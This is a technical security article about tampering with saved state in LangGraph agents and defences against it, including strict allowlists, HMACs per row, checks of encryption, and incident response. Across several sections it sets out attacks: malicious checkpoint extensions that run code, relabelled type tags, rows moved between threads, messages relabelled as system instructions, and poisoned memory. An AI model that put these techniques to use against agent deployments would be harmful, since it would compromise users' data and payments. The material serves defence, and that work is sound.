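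Suppose a shop's support agent keeps a `RefundRequest` in its state. The developer defined this class in `shop.models`. It has an order number, an amount of 50.00 saved as a `Decimal`, and a method that checks whether the refund needs a manager's approval. While the agent is paused overnight, an attacker with write access adds an extension to the checkpoint that names an operating-system function.

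The next morning the loader reads the checkpoint. The result depends on the setting:

| Setting | The amount | The `RefundRequest` | The attacker's function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `True` | `Decimal` | `RefundRequest`, with a warning | Runs, with a warning |
| `None` | `Decimal` | Plain dictionary | Doesn't run |
| A list containing `RefundRequest` | `Decimal` | `RefundRequest` | Doesn't run |
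| Environment variable on, and `RefundRequest` declared in the state schema | `Decimal` | `RefundRequest` | Doesn't run |

With `None`, the dictionary still contains the order number and the amount but lacks the approval method, so the agent stops with an error when a node calls that method. This is safer than running the attacker's function, but the error appears later, in the refund code. Microsoft's filter reports a blocked type while loading the checkpoint, which makes the problem easier to trace.

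To list the class by hand, the developer passes it to the serializer and gives the serializer to the checkpointer:

```
serde = JsonPlusSerializer(allowed_msgpack_modules=[RefundRequest])
checkpointer = SqliteSaver(connection, serde=serde)
```

LangGraph compares the module and class names exactly. If the developer later moves `RefundRequest` to `shop.refunds`, old checkpoints still contain the name `shop.models`. A list with only the new name would block them.

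### Patched but not protected

GitHub lists `langgraph` 1.0.10 as the version that fixes CVE-2026-28277, but upgrading adds only a warning unless the operator also turns on the allowlist. The entry for the same flaw in another database, *PYSEC-2026-83*, which OSV distributes, still contained the sentence "No known patch is public" after an update on 20 May, more than two months after LangChain released the allowlist. An operator who relies on that entry may wrongly think that nothing can be done.

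The latest releases before December 2026 still allowed unregistered types by default, although LangChain advises developers of new applications to set the environment variable or pass an explicit list. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no change to the default in the main library either, up to version 1.2.24 of 20 November. Eight months after version 4.0.1, LangChain still hadn't introduced the block on unregistered types announced in the warning sog saw.

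Developers can also easily miss the setting. The serializer section of LangChain's main guide to checkpointers covers how to turn on pickle fallback and encryption but doesn't mention strict mode. Anyone unsure whether a deployment is strict can test it by saving an object of a harmless class that isn't in any schema or list, then loading it. If it comes back as an object of that class, the loader still isn't restricting types.

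### What strict mode costs developers

LangGraph's warning includes instructions to add a type to `allowed_msgpack_modules` "to silence" the message. But passing a list also makes the serializer strict, which the warning omits. A developer who registers one class can therefore lose every other custom class in the checkpoint.

That is a particular problem for companies that build on LangGraph. UiPath wanted to register a few of its own classes without affecting those its customers had written, but any list it passed would have applied to the customers' classes too. In *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a UiPath developer asked for a way to add types without changing the rest of the policy.

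UiPath also found that setting the list in `langgraph.json`, a project's configuration file, had no effect in LangGraph's development runtime. LangChain documents an `allowed_msgpack_modules` entry for that file on its reference site, where `null` stands for strict mode. When UiPath's developer gave the entry an obviously invalid value, the program started without an error. A team that set the entry to `null` and tested its agent in that runtime would have seen every class load, and might have concluded that strict mode was compatible with its application.

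Open defaults prevent these problems but also hide them. If LangChain blocks unregistered types in a later version, applications whose developers ignored the warnings will fail in the same ways when upgraded. Developers can find the missing classes earlier by collecting the warnings from a test system, then add to the list only those they have confirmed belong to the application. Copying every class name from a production log into the list would be risky, because an attacker's type produces the same kind of warning.

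### What the allowlist doesn't cover

A checkpointer without a `with_allowlist` method can't receive the automatic list. LangChain warns in its advisory that enforcement may then be skipped, with only a log message. If the checkpointer uses LangGraph's default serializer, strict mode should still apply but allow only the built-in types, so the application's own objects would come back as dictionaries. If it creates a serializer with its own settings, the loader may remain unrestricted.

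Clements, in *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules*, explained that users of MongoDB's checkpointer couldn't pass any options to its serializer, including the allowlist for the JSON branch. MongoDB has since resolved the issue, but other third-party checkpointers may have the same limitation, so an operator needs to check the checkpointer as well as LangGraph itself.

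The developer of a custom checkpointer can also add a loader that the list doesn't cover. LangChain tells these developers not to pickle a checkpoint's metadata directly, but only because LangGraph's serializer produces more readable output and handles versions better, and it says that pickle "works". A developer who didn't need those advantages could use pickle for the metadata, and an attacker could then put a malicious pickle there, whatever the msgpack setting.

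The default serializer for caches probably follows the environment variable, but LangChain describes the automatic list as applying to checkpointers. A node result containing a custom class might therefore load correctly from a checkpoint but come back from the cache as a dictionary.

The serializer also accepts a custom extension hook, which replaces the normal one and can ignore the allowlist. LangChain calls this an intentional escape hatch. It might suit an application that has its own complicated type, but the developer then also has to write the code to check which types are allowed.

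Even when the list works correctly, it only establishes that the application expects a type. Rebuilding an object usually runs its constructor, which can do more than fill in fields. Suppose the shop's state also includes a `ReportFile` class whose constructor creates a file at the path it receives. The automatic list would permit the class because it appears in the schema, and an attacker could then choose where the agent creates a file. LangGrinch relied on a real example, a permitted LangChain class that sends a web request when instantiated. Classes that an agent saves should therefore only hold data, with any file or network access in separate functions that the loader doesn't call.

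### Research on allowlists for pickle

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same trade-off for longer, because people often share trained models as pickle files. In 2022, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, introduced a restricted loader that permits only a small set of functions. PyTorch made this loader the default about two years later, but LangChain has not yet made strict mode its default.

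The change didn't protect everyone. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular model collections on Hugging Face that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15%), at least one model needed something PyTorch's loader didn't allow. The developers of flair, a language-processing library, turned the restriction off in their own code to let its models load, so flair's users lost the protection without choosing to.

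PickleBall is meant to produce a list that fits each library. It takes the permitted types from source code, as LangGraph does for its automatic list. It starts with the class of the model that the user expects to load, finds the types of that class's attributes, and repeats the search on those types until it finds no new ones. If a class defines its own instructions for rebuilding an object, PickleBall adds the function they call to the list.

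PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a pickle may import and what it may call as a function. For the 16 libraries in the study, it allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports but only 61 to 64 functions. The separate function list matters because the import lists were far broader than necessary. The models used at most 63 imports and 11 functions.

When a model refers to something outside the import list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and continues loading. The placeholder raises a security error if the program later tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training details that aren't needed to run them, and with placeholders these details no longer prevent loading. LangGraph's dictionaries also let loading continue, but they raise no security error, so the application may keep using them without anyone noticing.

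Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, which examine models for signs of an attack. The test set contained 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious models stopped or detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 (62.3%) | 84 (100%) |
| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 84 (100%) |
| ModelScan, a scanner | 236 (93.7%) | 75 (89.3%) |
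| ModelTracer, a scanner | 252 (100%) | 44 (52.4%) |

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to make a list for a library, and has to do so again only when the library changes. It added less than 3% to loading time on average. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before their analysis would work.

Of the 51 harmless models that PickleBall rejected, 44 belonged to two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The researchers attributed these failures to inconsistent names. A model might refer to `models.common.Conv` while the list contained `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. LangGraph also compares names exactly, so it's likely to have similar failures when developers reorganise their code.

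PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is not conclusive, because none of the models was designed to defeat it by combining functions that its lists permit. Researchers had collected 82 of the models from Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that combined permitted functions to defeat PickleBall, but they did not rule one out.

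*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reports an attack that gets past PyTorch's restricted loader. The attack replaces the code behind a permitted name, so the loader approves the name and then runs the attacker's version. A list of permitted names therefore protects a program only if those names still refer to the original code. An attacker who can only change rows in a checkpoint database would probably need another flaw to replace code in the agent's environment.

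Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DITTO* that a function's name is also a poor guide to intent, because a harmless model and a malicious one can use the same function. Their scanner simulates the unpickling without running any dangerous function, then judges each such function by how the model uses it. In their tests, it found all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This approach suits a model that someone downloads once and can inspect before use, but it would be harder to apply to an agent, which may load a new checkpoint every time a user sends a message.

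### Saving plain data and checking it against a schema

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by not saving custom objects. The shop's agent could save the refund as a dictionary of text:

```
{"order": "A-17", "amount": "50.00"}
```

The application loads the dictionary and checks it against a fixed schema. The schema might require exactly two fields, an order number in the right form and an amount between zero and the price of the order. If the dictionary passes, the application's own code creates a `RefundRequest`. The saved data supplies only the values for that class, so it contains no class name for an attacker to change.

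Sometimes the conversion is trivial. The forum user JuR-0 couldn't save MongoDB's `ObjectId`, a type of identifier, because LangGraph's serializer didn't support it. The reply in *ObjectId handling by msgpack in MongoDb checkpointer* suggested converting each identifier to text when it enters the agent's state. For a large application with dozens of nested classes, writing and maintaining the conversions would take much more work. The developer also has to decide how to handle old records when a class changes, for example by filling in a currency that earlier refunds didn't have.

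The developer still needs strict mode, because the schema check happens only after loading. But strict mode is easier to use with an agent that keeps only plain data and standard message objects in its state, because the agent has few custom classes to register or lose. Old checkpoints can still contain such classes, so the developer may have to keep them registered until the conversations using those checkpoints have ended or the application has converted the checkpoints.

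Model sharing offers some evidence that developers can move to plain data. Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, holds a model's numerical values and has no way to name a function. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two studies used different methods, and the second left out older repositories, so the figures don't measure a decline in pickle use. But they suggest that most developers of new models can do without pickle. The same move is harder for agent developers because agent state is more varied than a model's numbers.

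Unlike an allowlist of types, a schema can also catch some false content. If an attacker changes the refund from 50.00 to 5,000.00, both values are valid decimals, and the msgpack hook will rebuild either. The shop's schema would reject the larger one if the order cost 80.00. But it would accept a false refund of 75.00, because nothing in the saved record shows that the customer asked for less.

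## Protecting the backend and limiting the agent process

To catch a false but plausible refund, the loader must verify that the application wrote the saved bytes. It can do this before decoding anything by checking a message authentication code stored beside each row.

### A keyed code for each row

A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the message by recomputing the code and comparing the two. Without the key, an attacker can't, in practice, find the right code for a new message, even after seeing many other messages with their codes. An ordinary hash wouldn't help, because an attacker who changed the row could compute a new hash too. HMAC, a common type of MAC, combines a hash function with a key.

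A checkpointer could use it as follows, with capitals for values that come from the backend:

```
save(thread, id, state):
    tag, data = serialize(state)
    code = HMAC(key, pack(thread, id, tag, data))
    insert a row with thread, id, tag, data and code

load(thread):
    fetch the newest row for thread
    expected = HMAC(key, pack(thread, ID, TYPE_TAG, SAVED_BYTES))
    if CODE is missing or differs from expected: raise an error
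    return deserialize(TYPE_TAG, SAVED_BYTES)
```

The check has to come before `deserialize`, because `deserialize` would run any code in a malicious record. The `pack` function joins the fields and includes the length of each. Without the lengths, thread `12` with checkpoint `3` would produce the same input as thread `1` with checkpoint `23`.

When loading a row, the checkpointer checks it using the thread that the application asked for and ignores the thread named in the row. Otherwise, if a manipulated query returned a genuine row from someone else's conversation, that row would pass the check.

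In LangGraph, this code belongs in the checkpointer. LangChain's published sample implementation passes the serializer only the object to save, or the tag and bytes to load, without the thread or checkpoint ID. Editing the state with `update_state` doesn't invalidate existing codes, because the method creates a new checkpoint and leaves the old one unchanged. Copying a thread requires new codes because the thread ID changes.

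### Moving and relabelling genuine rows

Suppose the code covers everything except the thread. An attacker with write access and an ordinary account at the shop copies the newest row from Alice's conversation into their own thread. The code is still valid, so the agent resumes Alice's conversation for the attacker, who can ask for a summary of it. If a manager had just approved Alice's refund, the attacker could also ask the agent to send the money to another account.

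Leaving the type tag out of the authentication code can lead to code execution. Suppose customers can upload files, and one of the agent's nodes returns the file as raw bytes. LangGraph saves each node's output in its own row and tags this one `bytes`, so the loader returns the contents unchanged. An attacker uploads a file containing a malicious msgpack record, and the application computes a valid authentication code for the row. The attacker then changes the tag to `msgpack`. If the authentication code covers only the bytes, the row still passes the check, and the loader sends the attacker's file to the msgpack decoder.

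One checkpoint can have many rows for node outputs, so for these rows the code should also cover the task, the channel and the row's position. If the code left out the channel, an attacker could move a customer's message into the part of the state that holds the manager's decision. The metadata and the parent checkpoint's ID need protection too. A cache entry doesn't belong to a thread, so its code should cover the cache key and the expiry time.

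The risk of leaving part of the stored data unauthenticated depends on what that part controls. Google's *Wire Format* describes Tink, a cryptography library that puts a five-byte prefix before encrypted data to suggest which key to use. Tink doesn't authenticate the prefix, and Google warns developers not to rely on it for security. A false prefix can at most make Tink try the wrong key first, whereas a false type tag in LangGraph selects a different decoder. By contrast with Tink, the Rust format for collections of vectors described in docs.rs' *Module checkpoint* authenticates its 16-byte header, which identifies the cipher and the key.

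### Replaying an old row

A valid authentication code proves that the application saved a row at some point, but it doesn't stop an attacker from rolling the agent back by deleting a thread's newest checkpoints.

To detect this, the application can record each thread's newest checkpoint ID in a place that people with access to the backend can't change, such as a small database with a separate account. The loader then refuses any checkpoint older than the recorded one. The application should save the checkpoint first and then update the record. If it crashes in between, the loader finds a checkpoint newer than the record, which it can accept because only the application could have computed its code. If the application updated the record first, a crash before the save would leave only older checkpoints, which the loader would refuse as if there had been an attack.

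Time travel needs an exception because it loads old checkpoints. The application should then check that the user is allowed to rewind the conversation.

An attacker can also remove a row from the middle of the history. This is a particular risk with DeltaChannel, which rebuilds a value from the changes recorded in older rows. LangChain warns that if one of those rows is missing, LangGraph can rebuild the value as empty without reporting an error. The attacker could therefore erase the agent's message history while every remaining row still had a valid code.

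In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) use HMACs to link the entries of an agent's memory. Each entry's HMAC covers its position, its content and the previous entry's HMAC, so removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Their system, LoopHarness, also saves authenticated checkpoints that include the log's length, which reveals entries missing from the end. But someone who restored an old log together with its matching checkpoint could pass both checks, unless the system kept the latest length somewhere else.

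### Which attacks the code stops

The code stops an attacker who writes directly to the backend, as long as the key isn't stored there too. It detects a malicious record, a changed refund amount and a customer message relabelled as a system instruction. Microsoft warns about such relabelling in its own framework, because models treat system messages as the most trusted input.

Keeping the key out of the backend takes some care, because a backup may contain both the SQLite file and the settings file with the key. If the key is in an environment variable, a flaw such as LangGrinch could expose it. An external key service can compute the codes without giving the key to the agent process. An attacker running code in that process could still use the service to sign records, but couldn't copy the key and keep signing from another machine.

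The code also stops Porat's SQLite attack, because the attacker can't compute a code for the invented row. A manipulated query that returns someone else's genuine checkpoint also fails, because the loader checks the code against the requested thread.

Protecting the backend doesn't help when the application itself saves malicious data, as in CVE-2025-64439, or when an attacker gets the agent to save a false memory.

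Wu and colleagues allow for this case by assuming that an attacker can get text into memory through the agent's own summaries. LoopHarness gives each entry a trust level, which can fall automatically but can't rise without a signed authorization. In their tests, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the other defences. LoopHarness has five components, so these figures don't show how much the codes contributed. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) similarly concludes that an attacker shouldn't be able to give untrusted memories more authority by disguising where they came from.

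### What LangGraph's EncryptedSerializer protects

LangGraph's closest built-in feature is `EncryptedSerializer`, which wraps another serializer and encrypts the bytes it produces. Developers who host LangGraph themselves have to turn it on. On LangSmith, setting the `LANGGRAPH_AES_KEY` environment variable is enough.

Encryption hides data but doesn't necessarily reveal changes to it. AES, the cipher LangGraph uses, works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a *mode* determines how it handles longer data. In CTR mode, changing one bit of the encrypted data changes the same bit of the decrypted data. An attacker who knows part of the saved text, perhaps because they typed it into the chat, can change that part to anything of the same length. With enough known text, they could create a malicious record. *Symmetric encryption*, a page in a Python cryptography library's documentation, tells developers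 to add a message authentication code (MAC) in nearly all contexts, or use an authenticated mode, which combines encryption and change detection.

LangChain's documentation settles only some of what a developer needs to know:

| Question | What the documentation establishes |
| --- | --- |
| Which cipher mode does it use? | AES, with no mode named |
| Does it detect changes to the encrypted bytes? | Unclear, because this depends on the mode |
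| Does the encryption cover the type tag? | Apparently not |
| Does the loader accept unencrypted rows? | Unclear |

LangChain's *from_pycryptodome_aes* describes the function that sets up the cipher only as using "AES encryption". The PyCryptodome library, which the function is named after, offers authenticated modes such as CCM. PyCryptodome's *Modern modes of operation for symmetric block ciphers* shows a CCM call that decrypts the data and checks it for changes. LangGraph may well use an authenticated mode, but its documentation doesn't specify one.

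According to LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* reference page, the class produces a type tag and bytes, then encrypts the bytes. LangChain's *encrypt* page shows that the cipher receives only those bytes, not the tag. PyCryptodome can also authenticate a header, which could hold the tag and thread ID, but LangGraph's cipher interface has no parameter for one.

Even with an authenticated encryption mode, an attacker could probably relabel an encrypted upload as msgpack or move an encrypted row to another thread. Moving a row could also expose its contents, because someone who can't read Alice's encrypted conversation could copy it into their own thread and ask the agent what it says.

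The most important uncertainty is whether the loader accepts unencrypted rows. If it does, an attacker can bypass the encryption without a key by inserting an ordinary row tagged `msgpack`. Developers who turn on encryption for an existing database have a reason to want this behaviour, because their old conversations would otherwise stop loading.

LangChain recommends something similar for JSON fields in its Agent Server, the software that hosts agents. In its example of a custom decryption function, any value without the encryption prefix passes through unchanged. This is a reason to test whether `EncryptedSerializer` treats checkpoints the same way, though it doesn't prove that it does. On its *encrypted* page, which also documents the encryption class, LangChain repeats its warning about write access to the database and recommends strict mode, but doesn't suggest encryption as a remedy.

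A developer can settle these questions for an installed version by examining the source code or running three tests on a copy of the database:

1. Change one byte of an encrypted row. Loading it should fail.
2. Replace an encrypted row with one that the ordinary serializer produced from a harmless value. If the value comes back, the loader accepts unencrypted rows.
3. Copy an encrypted row to another thread. If it loads there, the encryption doesn't tie rows to their conversations.

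Until the value has failed to load in the second test, it's safest to treat the encryption only as protection against people reading the data. A developer can supply a different cipher, but it won't receive the thread or tag either, so the checkpointer still needs the MAC.

Encrypting each customer's data with a separate key would limit the damage. A row moved from one customer's thread to another's should then fail to decrypt if the encryption mode detects changes. LangChain supports per-customer keys through custom encryption on Agent Server, while its built-in encryption uses one key for the whole deployment.

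Adding MACs to an existing database creates the same compatibility problem as adding encryption. If the loader accepts old rows without a MAC, an attacker can leave the MAC out. The developer should convert the old rows once and then reject any row without a MAC. Adding a MAC to a planted row would make it look genuine, so the conversion should first decode each row with strict types in an isolated process and compare important values with other records. It should add MACs only to rows that pass these checks.

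### Restricting access to the backend

A MAC can't prevent an attacker from deleting saved state or overwriting it with garbage. To prevent that, operators have to limit who can write to the backend.

Each service should have its own database account. The agent service needs to read and write checkpoints but usually doesn't need permission to change the table structure, so an administrator can set up the tables with a different account. A reporting service may need only read access, but if it displays old conversations through LangGraph's loader, it needs the same protection as the agent.

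Applications shouldn't share a cache server unless it is acceptable for a break-in at one to affect the others. If the shop's support agent has its own Redis server, with a password and a closed network, an attacker who breaks into the newsletter application can't reach the agent through the cache.

The agent's tools shouldn't be able to reach the backend. If a tool can edit files, the operator should keep the checkpoint database outside the folders that tool can access. A tool that queries business data should use a database account that can't access the checkpoint tables. A container for running shell commands shouldn't include the checkpoint folder.

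Developers who write their own checkpointer also need to keep users' values out of the text of database queries. LangChain's sample code sends thread and checkpoint IDs as parameters. One query covers a varying number of checkpoints, so the code inserts only the right number of question marks into its text and sends the values separately. Parameters generally can't replace column names, so an application that lets users choose a search field should check the name against a fixed list.

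Amazon describes similar precautions for its SageMaker service, which can load pickled checkpoints of AI models during training. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* says the storage bucket becomes part of the training cluster's trust boundary. It advises operators to let only that cluster's users and roles reach the bucket and to log access. It also warns about bucket names, because an attacker may be able to take over a bucket the program still uses.

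### Limiting what malicious code can do

The operator can also limit the damage from a successful attack. In the shop, the support agent may need to issue refunds, but its process doesn't need the payment company's key. A separate payment service can hold the key, check the order and enforce the refund limit. Malicious code in the agent process could then request refunds within those rules, but it couldn't send arbitrary payments.

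The remaining credentials should have narrow permissions. The model key can have a spending limit, and the database account can be limited to the tables the agent uses. Network rules can allow outgoing connections only to the model provider, the backend and the tool services. These rules make it harder for an attacker to send stolen data elsewhere or attack other machines, although the attacker may still misuse one of the permitted services.

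For old data that requires an unsafe loader, a developer can move the decoding itself to a separate process without credentials or network access:

1. The agent process fetches the row and checks its MAC.
2. It sends only the type tag and bytes to the decoding process.
3. The decoding process loads them and returns plain JSON.
4. The agent process checks the JSON against a schema and creates its own objects.

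Python's `multiprocessing` library normally transfers objects between processes as pickles. If a malicious record takes over the decoding process, that process can send back a malicious pickle, whose code then runs in the agent process. Returning the decoded data as JSON avoids this.

The developer should also start a fresh decoding process for each conversation, because code in one customer's record could otherwise alter what the process returns for the next customer. Starting a process takes time, and someone has to write the conversion to JSON, so this arrangement suits a migration or an old pickle database better than a busy chat service. A fresh decoding process can still return false data, so the agent process still needs the schema check.

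### What to do after suspected tampering

An operator who follows LangChain's advisory in GCVE and rotates credentials, but then resumes an agent from a malicious checkpoint, may give the attacker the new credentials too.

The operator should first stop every process that loads the saved state, including history viewers, and block the suspected route to the backend. Investigators need a copy of the backend, its logs and records of what the agent process did. They shouldn't open the copied checkpoints with the normal loader, since a parser that displays extension data without rebuilding objects is safer.

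If an attacker's code may have run in the agent process, it could have changed the installed program, so the operator should rebuild the process from a clean image with a fixed and restricted loader. The operator should then replace every credential the old process could read, including database passwords, model keys and the keys that protect saved state. LangChain's built-in encryption supports gradual key rotation, which is convenient for routine changes. After a key is stolen, though, a loader that still accepts it may also accept records the attacker made with it.

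The operator can delete the cache, but checkpoints and memories are harder to replace. If the attacker had only write access to the backend, the operator can use MACs to find altered rows and the version record to detect rollbacks. If the attacker ran code in the agent process, they may have used the key to sign false rows, so a valid MAC from that period is not evidence that a row is genuine.

A backup from before the break-in is then more reliable. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) recommends regular snapshots of validated memory, with a tree of hashes that makes later changes easy to detect. The hashes can't show whether the contents were true when the agent saved them.

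Restoring a backup also rolls the agent back, so it may repeat actions. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. Before restarting the shop's agent, the operator should compare the restored state with the payment company's records and mark refunds that have already gone out. The operator should also compare the log of approvals with the log of completed actions. In Zheng and colleagues' example of a reused approval, only this comparison would reveal the unauthorized deletion.
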